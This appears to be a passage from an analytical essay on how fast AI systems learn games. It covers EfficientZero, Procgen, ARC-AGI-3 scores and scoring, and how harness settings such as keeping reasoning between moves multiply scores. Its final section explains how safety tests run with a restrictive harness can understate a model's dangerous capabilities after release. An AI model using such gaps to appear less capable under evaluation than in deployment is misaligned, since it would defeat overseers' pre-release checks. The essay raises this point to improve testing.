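Ye and colleagues more than doubled the best median score on Atari 100k in one step, with an agent trained on only four graphics cards. An estimate posted online at the time put the equipment at under 10,000 dollars, assuming consumer cards. Developing the agent took more computing than training it once, since three runs of all 26 games come to about 2,200 GPU-hours, or 23 days on four cards, and failed ideas needed testing too. Even so, a small group could do all of this, so following only the spending on the largest training runs would have given no warning of the advance.

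Deep learning's need for huge amounts of data had been one of the strongest arguments that it could not lead to general, human-like ability without fundamentally new ideas. Commentators thought EfficientZero weakened that argument because it started with random weights and no knowledge of the world. Its gains came from three fairly simple changes, and one commentator inferred that engineers could find many similar improvements if they had time to test them. Another called model-based reinforcement learning the right path to general AI and thought that work on language had probably delayed progress by distracting researchers from it. Sceptics replied that the 500-fold gain in data efficiency relied on a weak baseline and that the 26 Atari games tested left out the hardest ones.

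The advance was sudden and took few resources, but it did not lead to a series of similar advances, and benchmark scores rose much more slowly afterwards. The forecast about language research has proved less accurate, because language models are now the fastest systems at learning unfamiliar games.

EfficientZero's advance also depended on hardware. The agent makes up for limited play with billions of calls to its model, which is practical only because a few graphics cards can make that many within hours. Cheaper computation therefore makes sample-efficient methods of this kind more useful.

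The ARC Prize, an annual competition, is a newer case. In its ARC-AGI-2 contest, systems must work out the rule behind an unfamiliar visual pattern from a few examples. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that the winning score rose from 24.03% to 91.25% in a year. A network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard. That is well above the previous year's winning score, although the winners' scores come from a separate private test.

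Yi-Chia Chen's winning system ran without internet access and used open-source AI, according to the press release *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026). If the open-source part was a large pretrained model, the entry was cheap only because someone else had already paid for the expensive training.

### New levels of a familiar game

The training recipes behind MuZero and EfficientZero carry over quite widely, to control of simulated bodies, video compression and integer programming, but in each case researchers trained a new network. The trained networks are much less flexible, since each EfficientZero network can play only the game it learned.

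Anand and colleagues (2021) tested agents on Procgen in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, which came out within days of EfficientZero. Procgen is a set of video games with randomly generated levels, so an agent can be trained on some levels and tested on new ones that have the same objects and rules but a different layout. The researchers trained MuZero on 500 levels of each game, with and without additional losses that made the network predict its own hidden states or reconstruct the screen. For comparison, they trained a version without a model, using the same network and the same amount of replay.

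Planning, the additional losses and more varied training levels all helped the agents on new levels, and together they gave the best results on the benchmark at that time. After training on the full range of levels, MuZero reached a normalised score of 0.68, or 0.93 when it also learned to reconstruct the screen. The model-free method PPO reached roughly 0.25, judging by a graph in a different paper. Reconstruction had hardly changed final scores in most of Hamrick and colleagues' tests, so its value seems to depend on how much the levels vary.

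Anand and colleagues also tried the same techniques on Meta-World, a benchmark in which a simulated robot arm must learn new tasks after training on others. The techniques did not consistently help, and the researchers concluded that transfer between tasks may need different methods from transfer between levels. This is a serious gap in the argument, because a system that learns quickly in the real world would constantly face new tasks. Togelius and colleagues describe an even more basic weakness of reinforcement learning, which is that just changing the colours or positions on the screen can make a trained agent useless.

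### Unfamiliar games: ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026, tests how quickly a system learns a game it has never seen. Each game is a turn-based puzzle on a 64 by 64 grid, with no instructions or stated goal. The player has to find out what the actions do and what counts as winning, and later levels combine the earlier mechanics in harder ways. According to *Schema* (2026), the benchmark has 25 public games with 183 levels, 55 semi-private games that only the organisers use for testing, and 55 private games for the competition.

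The score measures something close to sample efficiency. For each level, the organisers compare the number of actions $h$ in a human baseline with the number $a$ that the AI system needed:

$$\text{level score} = \left(\frac{h}{a}\right)^2$$

The score for a level is the square of the ratio of human actions to system actions. If a person needs 10 actions, a system that needs 20 gets 25%, and one that needs 100 gets 1%. Squaring the ratio makes it pointless to try every possible action. Later levels have more weight, and unfinished levels score zero. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), the organisers' report on the previous year's competition, equates action efficiency with "learning efficiency" and expects the benchmark to allow the first formal comparison between people and AI.

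Thinking between moves does not count as game experience, just as EfficientZero's searches do not count towards its 100,000 steps. Like EfficientZero, the human players had not seen the games before, but they already knew about puzzles, keys and doors.

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, no leading model reached 1%, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. People had solved all 135 games. By July, GPT-5.6 Sol had reached 7.8% and Claude Opus 5 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*. Scores were far higher in the autumn. The September figures below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, and the December figures come from Faisal.

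| Reported | Model | Standard set-up | With reasoning kept between moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.37% | — |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 38.3% (OpenAI's own test) |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | — |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | — |

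GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human player on 96% of levels. For this kind of game, the best AI systems now learn at least as efficiently as people.

The Decoder's launch article describes the human baseline as the second-best of ten first-time players, while the technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), uses the "upper-median" player, an easier standard. If the second-best player needs 20 actions and the upper-median player needs 30, a system that needs 60 scores 11% by the first standard and 25% by the second. Changing the baseline could therefore have doubled some scores, but it could not have raised them from below 1% to above 60%.

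The organisers observed that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state and planning moves. This is model-based learning, but the model is very different from MuZero's. In the courtyard example, MuZero's network learns that the key matters only after the agent has opened the door. A player who sees the key and writes down the guess "keys open doors" can plan to test it, and one successful attempt confirms the rule for every later level. Explicit rules are also a plausible way around a problem that He and colleagues found in MuZero, whose model was unreliable away from its own past play, because a rule applies equally well to moves nobody has tried.

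### How much the set-up matters

OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes switching on two API settings for GPT-5.6 Sol. The original test set-up discarded the model's reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again from what remained. One setting keeps the reasoning between moves, and the other, called compaction, summarises old material when the conversation gets too long. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had solved more than the first.

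The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* compares the resulting 38.3% with the official 7.8%, nearly a fivefold gain, whereas OpenAI reports a threefold gain. OpenAI cannot run the semi-private games itself, so its test probably used the public ones, and the two scores are not strictly comparable. Even a threefold gain is remarkable for a change that involved no training. François Chollet, who devised the benchmark, accepted general-purpose settings of this kind if testers report them along with the cost, but he ruled out software custom-made for the benchmark.

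Results for GPT-6 Astra show how memory and thinking can replace each other. Its operators can choose how long it reasons before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Notes only | Reasoning kept | Cost, notes only (dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 48,090 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 40,705 |
| Very high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 37,317 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 26,098 |

More reasoning raised the model's score a lot when it could carry forward only the notes it chose to write, but the effort level hardly mattered when it kept all its reasoning. More reasoning also made the test cheaper, because the model solved the games in fewer moves. At maximum effort, the 55 games cost about $475 each, which is a lot for a puzzle that a person can solve unaided. Like EfficientZero, the system needs less experience because it uses more computation.

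Custom software can also make a model appear to have learned when it hasn't. Researchers at Duke University and the organisers tested Claude Opus 4.6 with software handwritten for a particular game. It scored 97.1% on that game and 0% on an unfamiliar one.

### Other evidence on learning new games

Some of the rise on ARC-AGI-3 may reflect training on similar puzzles. Anthropic developed Claude Opus 5 after the format had become public. The Decoder considers it plausible that the company collected examples of good exploration and used reinforcement learning to reward it, which would not require access to the actual games. Results on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of interactive puzzles, give some support to this explanation. Opus 5 scored 43.4, level with the rival model Kimi K3 and Anthropic's Fable 5, and its gain over its predecessor, Opus 4.8, was far smaller than on ARC-AGI-3.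 It stated the hidden rules of a puzzle with common mechanics before making its first move, but it did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way.

If the model states the rules before its first move, it cannot have learned them from that game and must have recognised the type of puzzle. People do this too, but it makes the number of actions a poor measure of how fast a system learns something really new.

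*DiG-bench* (August 2026) raises the opposite possibility, that the early scores understated the models' ability to learn. It recreated the logic of five public ARC-AGI-3 games in short strings of text instead of grids. Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose preview version had scored 0.37% on ARC-AGI-3 in March, needed an average of 29 steps per level on these games, compared with 47 for people. Five games are a small sample, and the text versions could not match the originals exactly because some of the puzzles are spatial. But much of the models' difficulty at launch probably came from reading the grids and remembering earlier moves.

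These games are all short, but Togelius and colleagues have longer ones in mind. They wrote that when a language model is given a game it has not seen before, "the result is almost certain failure". The autumn scores on ARC-AGI-3 have since made that claim out of date for small turn-based puzzles. Togelius and colleagues propose a much more demanding test. According to Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games*, a system would have to play and win the 100 most popular games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without earlier training on any of them and in about the time a person needs. The article also cites research in which a curiosity-driven learning agent took around four million keyboard interactions, or 37 hours of continuous play, to finish a game, while people usually work out even new mechanics in under ten hours. By that comparison people are about four times faster,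 which is much less than the factors of hundreds between DQN and a human player.

*AI GameStore* tried something similar with 100 games in February 2026, and the best models scored less than 10% of the human average on most of them. Models at that time also scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3, so this result is a poor guide to what the December models can do.

*GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can keep improving through its own play. The agent sees only the screen of a Game Boy and can press only its buttons. One part of the benchmark uses five game series, each with one game for training and another for testing. The agent can explore the training game without a time limit, but it gets no rewards, instructions or demonstrations. It then attempts short tasks, such as navigation and combat. The ten games have 500 of these tasks in total.

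The agent looks for stretches of play that end in a screen unlike any it has seen, on the assumption that something important has just happened. A model that can read images reviews those stretches and writes a guide to the game, which the agent consults later. The researchers call this a partial success. It consistently beat two alternatives, including learning a world model, as the Atari agents do. The other part of the benchmark asks agents to complete two fan-made Pokémon games. Leading models know official releases such as Pokémon Red from their training data, but they could recall less than 30% of the steps needed to progress in the fan-made games, so an agent cannot finish those from memory.

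### Where the fast learners got their speed

EfficientZero and GPT-6 Astra are sample-efficient in different senses. EfficientZero trains from scratch on two hours of play in a single game. Astra needs very little play in a new game, but it has already trained on an enormous amount of text and other data. In total, Astra has used far more data than any Atari agent, though far less from the new game itself.

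Human players look more like Astra, because they start with years of experience. Large-scale pretraining plausibly plays the same role for language models. A pretrained model has already learned what keys, walls and enemies usually do, so it only has to find out which of those ideas apply. SIMA 2, one agent built on that principle, runs on Google DeepMind's Gemini models and plays several commercial 3D games, including No Man's Sky and Valheim. Google DeepMind (2026) describes it as a generalist that sees the screen, follows instructions in natural language and plays through ordinary keyboard and mouse controls.

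Pretraining on text was not enough by itself. The models that scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March had also been pretrained on most available text. Between March and September, the models improved at reasoning, and the test software began to let them retain their reasoning. The companies have not explained how much of the improvement came from additional reinforcement learning on interactive tasks, so outsiders can't tell how much the Atari researchers' methods contributed.

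If fast learning depends on prior knowledge, and companies obtain that knowledge through very large training runs, then the speed of learning should rise with spending on computation. The jump on ARC-AGI-3 was sudden, but it came from some of the best-funded companies, so it is little evidence that a small group with four graphics cards could do the same from scratch. The effect of OpenAI's two settings is better evidence for a hidden jump, since much of GPT-5.6 Sol's ability was already there and a software change released it.

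A simple calculation shows what the original argument gets right. Treat an agent's effective experience as the amount of play multiplied by how efficiently the agent uses it. On Dorner's estimates for Atari, the play used by the largest projects doubled every seven months and sample efficiency doubled every 11. Together they give a doubling time $T$ for effective experience of

$$\frac{1}{T} = \frac{1}{7} + \frac{1}{11}, \qquad T \approx 4.3 \text{ months}$$

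Anyone who tracked only the amount of play would have expected seven months, and in this sense capabilities advanced faster than the visible trend. But a forecast that included algorithmic progress at its usual rate would have anticipated this, so only progress faster than that rate should count as a surprise. EfficientZero was ahead of Dorner's trend, but on an easier set of games.

The two factors are also hard to separate, because agents often gain efficiency by using more computation per step. Better algorithms determine the pace of progress when experience is limited, as with a robot that has an afternoon to learn a task, because only efficiency can then improve. They save very little when a simulator produces millions of steps a second.

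### Testing a system before its release

The ARC-AGI-3 results matter for any test that developers run before releasing a model, including safety tests, because a score depends on both the model and the software around it. OpenAI makes this argument about benchmarks, and the figures support it. Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% in one set-up and 97.5% in another. Suppose a safety test checks whether a model can carry out some dangerous task over many steps, and the test software discards the model's reasoning after each step. The model may fail the task in the test and succeed after release, when users have the full interface, although the network has not changed.

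An agent that learns quickly from its own experience would widen this gap. A tester can check what the agent does in its first hours, but it might later have a guide to its surroundings, like those that Ashok and colleagues' agent writes for Game Boy games. The limited success of those guides suggests that agents do not yet improve this way very reliably. For now, the difference between set-ups is better documented. Safety testers should therefore meet Chollet's condition for the benchmark and state which settings they used and how much they spent.
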